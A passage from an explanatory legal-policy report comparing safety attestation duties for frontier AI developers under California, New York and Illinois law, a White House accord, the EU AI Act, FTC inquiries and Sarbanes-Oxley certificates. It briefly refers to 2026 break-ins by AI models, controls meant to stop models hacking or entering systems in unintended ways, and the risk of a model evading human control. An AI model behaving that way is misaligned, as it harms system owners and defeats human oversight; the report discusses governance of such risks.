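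Precise promises can distort judgement too. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design Anthropic's original policy, as saying that its strict conditions had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under that pressure. But any regime in which a single finding triggers a burdensome duty could create similar pressure, because the people who make the finding know what will follow from it.

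### The allegation over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, soon after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated its Preparedness Framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI had classified the model as "High" in cybersecurity, its first to receive that rating. The Midas Project argued that the rating should have triggered the framework's safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

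OpenAI's safety report could support either side. In the introduction, OpenAI said it was activating the associated safeguards, but on page 29 it acknowledged that the measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the company had meant to require misalignment safeguards only for a model that could also act independently over long periods. It also said it had no robust way to measure that ability. The writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler concluded that the framework was not ambiguous.

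If the Preparedness Framework was also the framework OpenAI had adopted for SB 53, the allegation raises two legal questions. The first is whether the safety report was misleading. OpenAI has a fair defence there, because it disclosed the problem in the same document, although on page 29, which few readers reach. It could also argue that its stated reading of its own framework was sincere and reasonable.

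Sincerity should help OpenAI much less on the other question, which is whether it complied with the framework. The good-faith exception applies to statements and does not excuse a failure to follow the framework, so an honest misreading would still be a violation. A court would have to decide what the document required, and the company's later explanation of its meaning would be only one piece of evidence. The admission that OpenAI could not measure long-range autonomy well is awkward for its reading, because if a safeguard depends on a capability that nobody can test, the company can never show that the safeguard was unnecessary.

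There appears to have been no public enforcement action over the allegation by the end of November 2026. This is weak evidence about who was right, since an attorney general may investigate in private or decide that a $1 million claim is not worth pursuing. The lack of public enforcement leaves the meaning of the duty unsettled. Gallagher points out that no independent body can resolve such a dispute before a company releases a model.

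Requiring an officer to certify compliance before the release might have helped. She would have had to choose an interpretation of the framework and, on a good form, write it down. She could then have signed truthfully based on OpenAI's interpretation, and outsiders would have known immediately which safeguard the company thought it could omit, though not whether that interpretation was correct.

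A second case in Gallagher's article concerns statements by a Google spokesperson. On 12 February 2026 Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini 3 models. It scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning benchmark on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. In its framework, Google had promised new evaluations after a material increase in performance. The spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older model and that its existing evaluations applied, but added that Google had also run further evaluations, which showed that it could launch the update safely. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed a week later, accompanied by separate safety documentation, and the Midas Project inferred that Deep Think had been running on the new model.

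The inference may be wrong, because the timing of two releases does not establish which model was behind the first. But if it is right, the first answer was a false statement about compliance with a framework, made in an email or a telephone call. SB 53's ban would cover that statement, though a yearly certificate probably would not.

### What developers must file, and what New York asks of banks

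New York and Illinois require every large frontier developer to make a formal filing, but it covers only the developer's identity, offices, owners and contact persons. A privately held company must list everyone who owns, or has owned in the past five years, at least 5 percent of it. A publicly traded company must list only those who own at least half of it, so many will have no owners to list.

A New York filing lasts two years and an Illinois filing one year, unless the model changes owner or the information changes materially before then. None of the required information concerns testing, safeguards or risk. After notice and a hearing, the regulator in either state can impose a penalty of $1,000 for each day that a company fails to correct false information. The penalty has no exception for good faith, which is reasonable for facts as simple as an address.

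New York gave its AI law to an unusual regulator, an office within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers and has long experience with signed certificates. The department's cybersecurity rule, Part 500, requires each covered financial firm to submit a yearly statement either certifying that it complied with the parts of the rule that apply to it or acknowledging that it did not. The firm must keep the supporting documents for five years, as Big I New York's *The Cybersecurity Certification of Compliance Has Changed* explains to insurance agencies. The firm's highest-ranking executive and its chief information security officer must both sign the statement.

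The best feature of Part 500 is the choice between two forms. A firm that has not complied can truthfully report its failures and say when it will fix them. SB 1047 required an officer to submit a statement of compliance, with no alternative form. If the company had not complied, she could only refuse, lie or hide the problem in careful wording. An officer who can lawfully report noncompliance has less reason to do any of these.

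The department has also acted against false certificates. In 2022 it fined Robinhood's cryptocurrency business $30 million for failures that included improperly certifying its compliance. The fine, which the company paid, also covered serious underlying defects, so it is unclear how much of it was for the certificate. Still, the case shows how a dated claim of compliance can help a regulator, which can compare it with what its examiners later find.

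New York's registration system for AI developers has nothing comparable so far. The portal opened on 10 November 2026, and National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* describes the steps. The developer sets up access, confirms that the person filing has authority to act for it, and submits the required information. That confirmation covers only the authority to file, and the guide mentions no certificate that the developer has complied with its framework.

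The department might be able to add a certificate of compliance to the filing, because its AI office controls the filing's form and, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes, can also make rules. A developer could object that the legislature listed the filing's contents and left safety out, and that the 2026 amendments were supposed to bring New York closer to California, which requires no such certificate. The objection has some force, because a certificate would be a new duty that goes well beyond a change of form.

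RAISE Act 2.0 would remove the doubt. According to PYMNTS, it would require a senior officer to certify the company's filings, along with annual outside audits and quarterly reports on research that AI systems carry out. These requirements would bring back much of what California abandoned in 2024. The officer's responsibility would depend on what she has to certify. She would answer for the test results if she certifies that the filings are accurate, and for the company's reading of its own framework if she certifies compliance with it, which can be ambiguous, as in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute.

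### The lead auditor's signature in Illinois

Of the three states, only Illinois requires a signature that concerns safety practices, and the signer is an outside auditor. Each large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties on frameworks, reports and truthful statements, describes any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The lead auditor signs the report to certify its results.

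The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may impose security measures, such as requiring the auditor to read documents on its premises and restricting note-taking, copying and the removal of papers. These limits are understandable for files that might help someone steal a model or build a weapon, but they make it harder for the auditor to later reconstruct what she saw.

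The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The developer may keep its permitted redactions even when officials ask to see the report. A regulator may therefore know that the lead auditor has certified a finding without knowing the evidence behind it.

An auditor who certifies a false result faces limited personal risk. The law fines a large developer that fails to have an audit, but it sets no penalty for a false certification by the auditor. SB 1047 would have fined such an auditor. An auditor who lied could still face a fraud claim or lose clients, and a professional firm may care more about its reputation than about any fine. Reputation is a weaker deterrent if only a few developers buy these audits and each is an important customer.

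The Illinois law may indirectly bring back executives' signatures. It requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards". In financial audits, these standards require the auditor to obtain a letter in which senior managers confirm that they have provided all relevant information and disclosed known problems. If auditors of AI companies adopt this practice, executives could end up signing statements about safety records even though no legislature required it. A false letter would probably also break the ban on misleading statements, because the ban is not limited to public statements. Illinois has not said whether its audits must work this way, and AI auditing standards are not yet as developed as those in accounting.

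An earlier version of California's SB 53 required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement in the same round of concessions as the higher fine. Another California bill, SB 813, originally proposed that state-approved private bodies certify AI models and that developers of certified models receive some protection in lawsuits, an arrangement similar to the early exemption in SB 1047. Published accounts conflict on whether a version of SB 813 became law in 2026. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency.

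### The objection to compelled speech

Companies can also argue that laws of this kind violate the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel or suppress their speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court for the western states considered a California law that required large social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court held that the reports forced companies to reveal their opinions on contentious political questions. It therefore applied strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show that a law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and found that the reporting requirements would probably fail.

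Elon Musk's company xAI has made a related argument against AB 2013, a California law that requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. xAI claims the law compels its speech and takes its trade secrets. A developer could say the same about a safety framework. It might consider the danger of a model evading human control to be science fiction, and object that the state is forcing it to treat this as a serious risk.

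The states usually answer that they can require a business to provide factual information about what it sells. The Supreme Court accepted this in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* in 1985, provided that the information is purely factual and uncontroversial and the duty is not unduly burdensome. A test result fits that description well. California made the same argument in the X Corp. case and lost because of what the reports contained, so a state cannot defend a reporting requirement just by calling it transparency.

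The flexibility of SB 53 and its successors should help them in court. A developer does not have to endorse the legislature's view, because it can write that it considers a risk remote, explain why and say how little it plans to do about it. It can also redact trade secrets, which addresses part of xAI's complaint. This flexibility makes the frameworks weak as safety rules but easier to defend as disclosure rules. The constitutional objection would be stronger if a state prescribed the conclusions or required companies to rate risks in the state's terms.

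The ban on false statements restricts speech, but states have long punished fraud and deceptive advertising, and a false report of a safety test is close to both. By contrast, a chief executive who tells a conference that fears about AI are exaggerated is expressing an opinion on a public controversy, even though the remark concerns catastrophic risk. Courts would probably read the ban to exclude such remarks, and a sensible attorney general would not bring a case over them.

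Requiring an officer's certificate would add an individual to the dispute. A head of safety who had to certify which tests her team ran and what they found would be stating facts about her company's product. Sign-off that the remaining risk is reasonable would also require her to state a judgement she may not hold, on a subject where experts disagree. Her lawyers could cite *X Corp. v. Bonta* against having to certify that judgement with some confidence, but certifying the test results looks much more like the certificates that businesses already sign.

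## Promises signed by company heads in Washington and Brussels

Most of the leading AI developers have signed at least one of two voluntary safety documents, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. A company that signs by choice cannot complain of compelled speech. Both documents consist mainly of promises, so neither is an attestation. The consequences of breaking those promises or refusing to sign differ between the two. No AI statute backs the accord, whereas the Code helps companies show that they comply with duties that apply whether or not they sign.

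### The accord's four layers

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the accord on 29 September 2026, after the year's break-ins by AI models. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for SpaceX, which owns xAI. The one-page text describes four layers of control, which Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* reproduces almost in full. The original text had no deadlines. The first were set on 3 December, when members of the administration's AI task force met the companies, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

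| Layer | What the company should do | Date set on 3 December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor its models' capabilities and alignment in training and deployment, and keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
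| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, and make sure the company acts on them | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The accord sets no penalties, puts no agency in charge of compliance and creates no government certification, as The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out. It also does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and decide with that auditor what to test. The results go to the board committee, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish them.

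The wording is also weak. The signatories wrote that they "believe each company should implement" the four layers. Connor Martin used to negotiate binding agreements with companies for CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks. In the Council on Foreign Relations article *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, he explains that a government lawyer would strike "believe" and "should" from such an agreement because nobody could ever show a statement worded that way to be false. He finds "will" only in the companies' promise to meet regularly about standards.

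Martin is right about that sentence, but the accord ends with a stronger one. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the signatories as saying that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not the law requires it. Here the six companies promise to act, rather than only giving an opinion about what companies in general ought to do, as in the earlier sentence. The promise doesn't specify when or how well they will do it.

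### Arguments over the accord

Zuckerberg called the accord "a significant positive step" because the leaders of every major American lab had committed to controls and several layers of review. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that it "sets forth expectations", as ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports. In WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026), Aalok Mehta, who directs AI research at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and once worked on AI policy at Google, argues that companies have good reasons to keep their word. They need customers to trust their products, he says, and many of their own staff worry about the risks.

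The accord was also quicker than legislation. The executives signed it after a lunch at the White House, while the FRONTIER Act is still waiting in Congress. *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026) traces the same reasoning to the voluntary pledges that President Biden obtained from many of these companies in 2023, when federal rules could not keep up with new models. The accord may also make a law easier to pass. Its signatories concede that writing the four layers into law may make sense over time, though Mehta does not expect this soon. A company that has publicly accepted outside audits will find it harder to tell Congress that they are unworkable.

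Critics mostly object that the companies will judge themselves. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, called the accord "deeply unimpressive" because it lets companies define safety on their own terms and attaches no consequences to a breach. The AI governance expert Luiza Jarovsky noted that it leaves "alignment" and "robust internal controls" undefined. Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* reports both criticisms, along with that of the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who reads the accord as an agreement not to be regulated. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, likewise objects that the companies can still decide the scope of their own oversight.

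Experience since 2023 supports the critics, at least in part. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 pledges, told Sanger that the Biden administration had known pledges alone would not be enough and had followed them with an executive order, which Trump later overrode. Sanger adds that the companies' own early-warning systems failed in 2026 and that the companies discovered nearly all the incidents after the fact. Three years of voluntary monitoring did not prevent serious break-ins, though nobody knows how many more incidents there would have been without the pledges. Martin complains that the new accord does not change the commercial incentive to keep pushing ahead.

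Mehta's argument about trust is also weaker than it looks, because customers can punish a broken promise only if they hear of it. An outside expert with permission to warn the public could help. Sanger says the accord improves on 2023 in this way, because the companies agreed to embed outside experts who could blow the whistle. But the published layers mention only an external auditor or evaluator, and include no right to go public. Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had separately backed embedded evaluators earlier in September.

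Even the one commitment that the accord states firmly, with the word "will", carries a legal risk. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that regular meetings to set standards may raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued the companies over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. A statute that required common standards would give the companies a better defence.

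The December dates make it much easier to check whether the companies are keeping their promises. On 1 January 2027, each company will either have hired an external auditor or not, whereas no date could have been set for its controls to become "robust". The board committee's date is less firm, because the companies only "aim" to meet it. The White House statement, as CNA reports it, names no auditors and mentions no consequence for missing a date.

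### What signing the EU Code means

Since 2 August 2025, the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has required companies that supply general-purpose models in Europe to document their models, inform the businesses that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce those risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws.

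The Act describes these duties only in general terms, and the Code explains them in more detail. Independent experts drafted the Code in consultation with companies and other groups, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers, while a longer chapter on safety and security is for those whose models carry systemic risk.

A provider that signs the safety chapter commits to writing a safety framework, deciding in advance how much risk it will accept, and assigning responsibility for risk within the company. It must send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model, explaining why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. It must also report serious incidents by fixed deadlines. The first report on a serious cybersecurity breach is due within five days of the company learning that its model was involved.

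The model report comes close to a safety attestation because it concerns a particular system and the Commission can rely on it. But the Code does not appear to require a named executive to vouch for the report.

The Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, included Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticised the rest as harmful to innovation. Meta refused to sign any of it. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Neither Nvidia nor the large Chinese developers were on the list.

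Meta must still comply with the law despite refusing to sign the Code. Providers that do not sign can design their own safeguards, but must show that these are an adequate way to comply. In guidelines published in 2025, the Commission suggested that they compare their measures with those in the Code and explain any gaps. It also warned that they might receive more requests for information.

Signing the Code makes it easier for a company to show that it complies with the Act. Adherence is not conclusive proof, however, and the Commission can still find that a signatory has broken the Act. When setting a fine, the Commission must take the company's commitments under the Code into account.

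Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fines cover breaches of the Act's duties and incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the Commission's requests for information. Negligence is enough, so the Commission does not have to prove that anyone lied. The Commission can also demand access to a model to evaluate it, and order a provider to restrict or withdraw it.

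### A true attestation in the AI Act

The Act does require a signed statement of fact for a different group of products, "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses people for credit. Before selling such a system, a company must prepare an EU declaration of conformity, which identifies the system and its provider and states that the system complies with the Act. The declaration must also cite any technical standards the provider relied on and name the body that carried out any outside assessment the law requires.

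The declaration carries the signer's signature, name and function, and the provider must keep it for ten years after the system goes on the market. The signer acts on the company's behalf, and the Act sets no minimum rank, so either a chief executive or an authorised compliance manager could sign. The declaration states that the provider issues it under its "sole responsibility". The signature therefore helps establish who approved the statement, but the main legal burden stays with the company.

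Like the certificate of compliance in early versions of California's SB 1047, the declaration mixes facts with judgements and has no qualifier such as "to the best of my knowledge". A provider that fails in its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of turnover.

None of this requires anyone to sign a declaration for a frontier model itself, even though a flaw in one could affect hundreds of products built on it. If a software company builds a recruitment tool on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, the software company makes a declaration only for the tool.

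The duty has not taken effect yet either. The EU postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as machinery and medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Until then, legislators can use the declaration as a model, but they have no evidence of how companies behave when they have to sign it.

### When a broken promise becomes deception

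American law has a partial substitute for the duties behind the EU Code. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Mehta calls this power the main way to enforce the accord. Customers may reasonably assume that a company will keep its public commitments, and if it does not, the FTC can argue that it deceived them.

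Under the FTC's long-standing policy, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The agency does not have to prove intent to deceive. This makes a broken promise easier to challenge, because the agency need not show that the executive already planned to break it when she signed it.

Facebook, now Meta, is the best-known example. In 2011 the FTC accused it of deceiving users by breaking its privacy promises, and the company settled by accepting an order on its future conduct. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion over charges that it had violated the order. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first offence of deception alone, so a company that breaks the accord might at first face only an order to change its conduct, and then a large fine if it violates that order.

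A case based on the accord would be easiest to win if it concerned a specific claim. Suppose a company advertises in February 2027 that an independent auditor checks its models, but it has not hired one. The advertisement is false and could persuade a hospital or a parent to choose its product. If the company has an auditor who does superficial work, the FTC would have to argue about what customers understood by an independent assessment. If the company has only failed to make its controls "robust", it can reply that the accord never defined the word.

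Deception law also gives companies a reason not to sign, because a developer that makes no promise cannot be held liable for breaking one, though it can still be liable for other misleading claims. The EU arrangement gives companies a reason to sign, because a company that refuses the Code keeps all its legal duties and must find another way to prove that it meets them.

### The FTC's inquiry

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026, the day after the companies signed the accord, that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The inquiry had begun that summer, so a breach of the accord cannot have prompted it. A senior official told ABC News that the agency was looking into alleged unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers.

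In mid-October the FTC subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the subpoenas also cover marketing materials, and cites an unnamed source who says the agency plans to seek testimony from top executives. Requesting both marketing materials and safety documents makes sense for a deception case, because investigators can compare what a company told customers about its safeguards with what its staff recorded.

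As far as the October reports show, the agency has not announced any findings. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reported that the agency had not said whether anyone had broken the law. Two weeks later, the agency confirmed the subpoenas but declined to comment further. A subpoena demands evidence and does not establish wrongdoing.

FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, the group Trump created in October to coordinate federal AI policy. He may have to decide whether to punish companies for breaking promises that the president has praised. The subpoenas went out after he joined the group, so his two roles have not stopped the inquiry so far. State officials can act without him, and eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October for alleged violations of consumer protection law.

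## Chief executives' certificates under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

A deception case against an AI company depends on what the company chose to tell its customers. Securities law, by contrast, has since 2002 required the chief executive and chief financial officer of every company that files regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to certify those reports in prescribed words.

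Congress imposed this duty in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which it passed in July 2002 after accounting frauds at the energy trader Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. Enron's former chief executive, Jeffrey Skilling, had told a congressional committee that February that he had known of nothing improper in the company's finances. A jury convicted him of fraud four years later, but prosecutors first had to reconstruct what he knew.

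The U.S. Department of Justice's *Field Guidance on New Criminal Authorities Enacted in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2002) explains that, before the Act, SEC forms required officers to sign company reports and most directors to sign annual reports, but the signers did not vouch for the reports' accuracy or completeness. In June 2002 the SEC proposed a rule requiring them to do so, and it soon ordered the chief executives and chief financial officers of the 947 largest companies to certify their recent filings. Congress then wrote two certificates into the Act, in sections 302 and 906.

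### The six clauses of section 302

Section 302 required the SEC to make companies file a certificate with every quarterly and annual report. The certificate has six clauses, only two of which are limited to what the signing officer knows.

| Clause | What the officers certify | Limited to their knowledge? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | They have reviewed the report | No |
| 2 | The report contains no untrue statement of a material fact and no misleading omission | Yes |
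| 3 | The accounts "fairly present" the company's condition and results | Yes |
| 4 | They are responsible for the company's internal controls, designed them so that material information reaches the signers, evaluated them in the past 90 days and reported their conclusions | No |
| 5 | They have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about significant weaknesses in the controls, and about any fraud by managers or by staff with a significant role in the controls | No |
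| 6 | The report states whether the controls changed significantly after the evaluation | No |

FindLaw advises that officers who certify under the first clause that they have "reviewed" a report need to have read and understood all of it. The third clause covers accounts that follow every accounting rule and still mislead, because the SEC has said that "fairly present" means more than technical compliance. An AI developer can likewise follow its own framework exactly and still mislead the public about a model.

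Internal controls are the checks a company uses to keep its records accurate, such as requiring two people to approve a large payment. The fourth clause makes up for the knowledge qualifier in the second and third. An officer who tells her staff to keep bad news from her can truthfully certify that she knows of no false statement, but she will struggle to certify that she designed a system to bring material information to her. The annual certificate in California's SB 1047 had neither a knowledge qualifier nor a clause like the fourth.

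The fifth clause requires officers to disclose a fraud by a manager "whether or not material". A finance manager who steals $2,000 from a large company has not materially affected its accounts, but the auditors can no longer trust the other records he controls. An AI engineer who deletes one unimportant test result raises the same doubt about the rest of the test file.

### The criminal certificate in section 906

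Section 906 requires a shorter certificate. The chief executive and chief financial officer must state that the report "fully complies" with the securities law on periodic reports and fairly presents the company's condition and results. The statement is not limited to what the officers know, but an officer who signs a false certificate commits a crime only if they knew that the report did not meet these requirements.

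The U.S. Code sets two levels of punishment. An officer who knowingly certifies a defective report faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine, and one who does so "willfully" faces up to 20 years and $5 million. The difference is unclear, because people who knowingly sign a false certificate usually do so on purpose. Courts in criminal cases often take "willfully" to mean that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. On that reading, an officer who knew the accounts were wrong but thought the certificate was a harmless formality would face the lower maximum.

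Section 906 sets no penalty for an officer who files no certificate, so filing nothing could be safer than filing a false one. Joe Biden, then a senator and the section's primary author, asked the Justice Department about this and published its reply in *Interpretation of Title IX of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, H.R. 3763* (Biden, 2003). The department said prosecutors could charge a wilful failure to file under the older Securities Exchange Act. Drafters of an AI attestation law could avoid the question by including a penalty for failing to attest.

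Before 2002, anyone who knowingly and wilfully filed a false company report already faced up to ten years in prison (Washington Legal Foundation, 2004). The new certificate mainly gave prosecutors a statement signed by a particular executive.

### How the question travels down the company

A chief executive cannot personally check every sale in a company with 50,000 employees, so many companies ask their managers to sign sub-certifications. The Act does not require these, but they are an obvious way to support the fourth clause of section 302.

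Suppose a software company's finance chief must certify quarterly revenue of $400 million. She asks each regional head to confirm in writing that every contract is in the accounting system, including any side agreement with a customer. The head of the European business asks her country managers for the same confirmation. The manager in Germany knows of an email that lets one customer cancel a €5 million order until December, so the company should not yet count the sale. He must report the email, refuse to sign, or knowingly sign a false statement. Either of the first two would warn the finance chief before she certifies the accounts.

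The benefit comes more from asking a specific question than from requiring a signature. If the finance chief had asked only whether the German accounts were "accurate", the manager might have signed without thinking about the email. Similarly, asking staff at an AI developer "Which tests did you run and leave out of the report?" would bring out more information than asking "Is the report complete?"

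A chain of signatures can also protect the people at the top. If the German manager lies, the finance chief's certificate may be wrong, but she can show that she asked the right question and had no reason to doubt the answer. That protection is fair if she really had no reason for doubt, but less fair if she had hundreds of managers sign the same form on the last day of the quarter and never read the replies. Junior employees may also sign whatever their managers give them. A company can reduce that risk by asking each person to confirm only what they did or saw.

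### Richard Scrushy and the rarity of convictions

The first convictions came in March 2003, when two former executives of HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation hospitals, pleaded guilty to crimes that included false certification, according to the Washington Legal Foundation. A grand jury indicted the company's founder and former chief executive, Richard Scrushy, that October. At his trial, several former finance executives testified against him, and his lawyers argued that these subordinates had run the fraud and hidden it from him.

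In June 2005 the jury acquitted Scrushy of every charge. The New York Sun's *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected* reported that false certification was only one of three dozen charges and that the jurors faced a 37-page verdict form. One lawyer told the newspaper that if the jury had decided Scrushy knew of the fraud, a finding of false certification would have been the next logical step. The acquittal is therefore weak evidence that the offence is hard to prove, but it shows that a signed certificate does not by itself establish what the signer knew, which was the point in dispute. In 2009 an Alabama judge, applying the lower standard of proof in a shareholders' lawsuit, held Scrushy responsible for the fraud and ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion.

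There appears to be no official count of convictions under section 906, but few cases are known, perhaps because prosecutors had little reason to use it. The same Act created a securities fraud offence with a maximum sentence of 25 years. Akin Gump's *Department of Justice has a big new stick* (2007) suggests that prosecutors preferred older fraud laws with a 20-year maximum because five more years did not justify the risk of using an untested law. They had even less to gain from section 906, because Congress had also raised the maximum for mail and wire fraud from five years to 20. A prosecutor who can prove that an executive knew the accounts were false can often prove one of those frauds too.

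It is hard to tell why convictions are rare. Executives may lie less because they fear signing a false certificate, or prosecutors may charge them with other crimes for the same lies. The SEC has also used section 906. Compliance Week reported actions against the top executives of two companies, and suggested that few people had noticed because both companies were small.

### SEC v. Jensen and the duty to have a basis

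The SEC can bring civil cases over false certificates without having to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. In *SEC v. Jensen* (2016), it accused the former chief executive and finance chief of Basin Water, a water treatment company, of reporting false revenue. The federal appeals court for the western states ordered a new trial and explained what the SEC's rule under section 302 requires.

The officers' signatures alone did not satisfy the rule. The court, quoted in Posner (2016), said that a person "cannot certify a fact about which one is ignorant". Officers need a "sufficient basis" to believe that the certificate is accurate. The phrase "based on my knowledge" is therefore less useful as an excuse, because an officer who has looked at nothing has no knowledge to base the statement on.

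Pillsbury's *Ninth Circuit Clarifies Whose “Misconduct” Triggers SOX 304 Disgorgement* explains that the majority did not decide what state of mind an officer must have to break the rule, while Judge Bea would have required at least recklessness. On his view, an officer who made a sincere but superficial check would usually escape liability. An AI attestation law could settle this in advance by stating how thoroughly the signer must check.

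The same case also concerned section 304 of the Act, which requires a company's chief executive and finance chief to repay bonuses and share-sale profits if misconduct forces the company to correct its accounts. The rule covers the 12 months after the faulty accounts first appeared. The court held that the two executives must repay even if someone else committed the misconduct and they knew nothing about it. A similar rule for AI might take back a bonus for a product launch if the company later had to withdraw its safety report because of misconduct. This would reduce the gain from a false statement without requiring proof that the signer lied.

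### Did certification change anything?

The SEC's 2002 order let researchers test whether investors cared about certificates. *Is CEO certification of earnings numbers value-relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) compared market reactions for large companies covered by the order whose executives certified on time with those for companies whose executives did not, and found no unusual reaction in either group. Investors may have learned nothing from the certificates, or they may already have worked out which companies had unreliable accounts.

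Hirtle (2006), in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, studied the 42 bank holding companies covered by the SEC's order. She found that certification brought share price gains beyond what general market movements would explain. Outsiders find it hard to judge the quality of a bank's loans, so a certificate may be worth more from a bank than from a manufacturer. AI developers probably resemble banks in this respect. But 42 companies is a small sample, and the summer of 2002 was unusual because Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act between the order and its August deadline.

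Both studies measured what investors believed, not whether accounts became more honest. Later researchers examined the accounts themselves. Lobo and Zhou's *Did Conservatism in Financial Reporting Increase after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act?* (2006) compared company reports from before and after the Act and the certification requirement. It found that managers became more cautious in their accounting estimates and recorded losses sooner relative to gains.

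In *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*, Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) found that managers increasingly used accounting estimates to improve reported profits before 2002. After the Act, managers did this less but turned more to business decisions that had the same effect, such as cutting research spending or offering discounts to bring sales forward. These decisions can harm the company without making its accounts false. An AI developer whose officers must certify test results might likewise respond by choosing easier tests.

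None of these results isolates the effect of the signature. The Act also created a regulator for auditors, restricted the other work that auditors could sell to their clients, made companies assess their internal controls every year, protected whistleblowers and increased the penalties for fraud and for destroying records. Publicity about Enron would probably have made executives more careful even without the Act. Nearly every listed company came under the certification rule at about the same time, so researchers have no good comparison group of companies whose executives did not sign.

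*The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) isolates the effect of another of the act's reforms, the section on internal controls. Smaller companies had extra time to comply with that section, so Iliev compared companies just above and below the size limit. The section led companies to report earnings more cautiously, but it was expensive, and on balance it lowered the market value of small companies. Certification has no similar exemption, so its effect can't be isolated in the same way.

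Most of the expense of certification lies in the checks that make an officer willing to sign. Erik Prusch, now head of the professional association ISACA, was a finance chief when the Act took effect. He says in ITPro's *ISACA CEO says AI compliance will be like 'SOX on steroids'* that companies needed several years just to find out what the Act required of them. He expects companies will have to do similar work on AI five or even ten times faster.

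### When an opinion misleads

An AI executive would probably rather sign "I believe this model is safe" than a list of test results. The Supreme Court considered a similar statement in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, had told investors that it believed its contracts were lawful. It said this in a registration statement, the document a company files before it sells new securities to the public. The federal government later accused Omnicare of taking kickbacks from drug makers, and pension funds that had bought its shares sued.

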